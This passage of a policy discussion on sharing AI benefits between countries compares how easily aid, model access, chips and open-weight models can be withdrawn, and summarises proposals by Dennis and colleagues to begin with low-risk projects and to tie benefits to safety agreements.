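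The forms of sharing also differ in how easily the giver can stop. A government can end aid in its next budget, and a company can cut off a country's access to its models within hours. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use this to coerce recipients. Chips inside the recipient's territory are harder to withdraw, though they age and need spare parts. A model whose files anyone can download is the hardest to withdraw, because nobody can take back the copies.

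For the same reason, nobody could withdraw a model that turned out to help people make weapons, and the owners of the most capable models have the most reason to refuse. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with low-risk projects, such as internet connections and AI tools for health or farming, while governments negotiate over the rest. They also think that states with leading AI companies could offer benefits to countries that join safety agreements. Those states would then have a selfish reason to keep providing the benefits, which foreign aid donors often lack, but only to countries whose cooperation they need.
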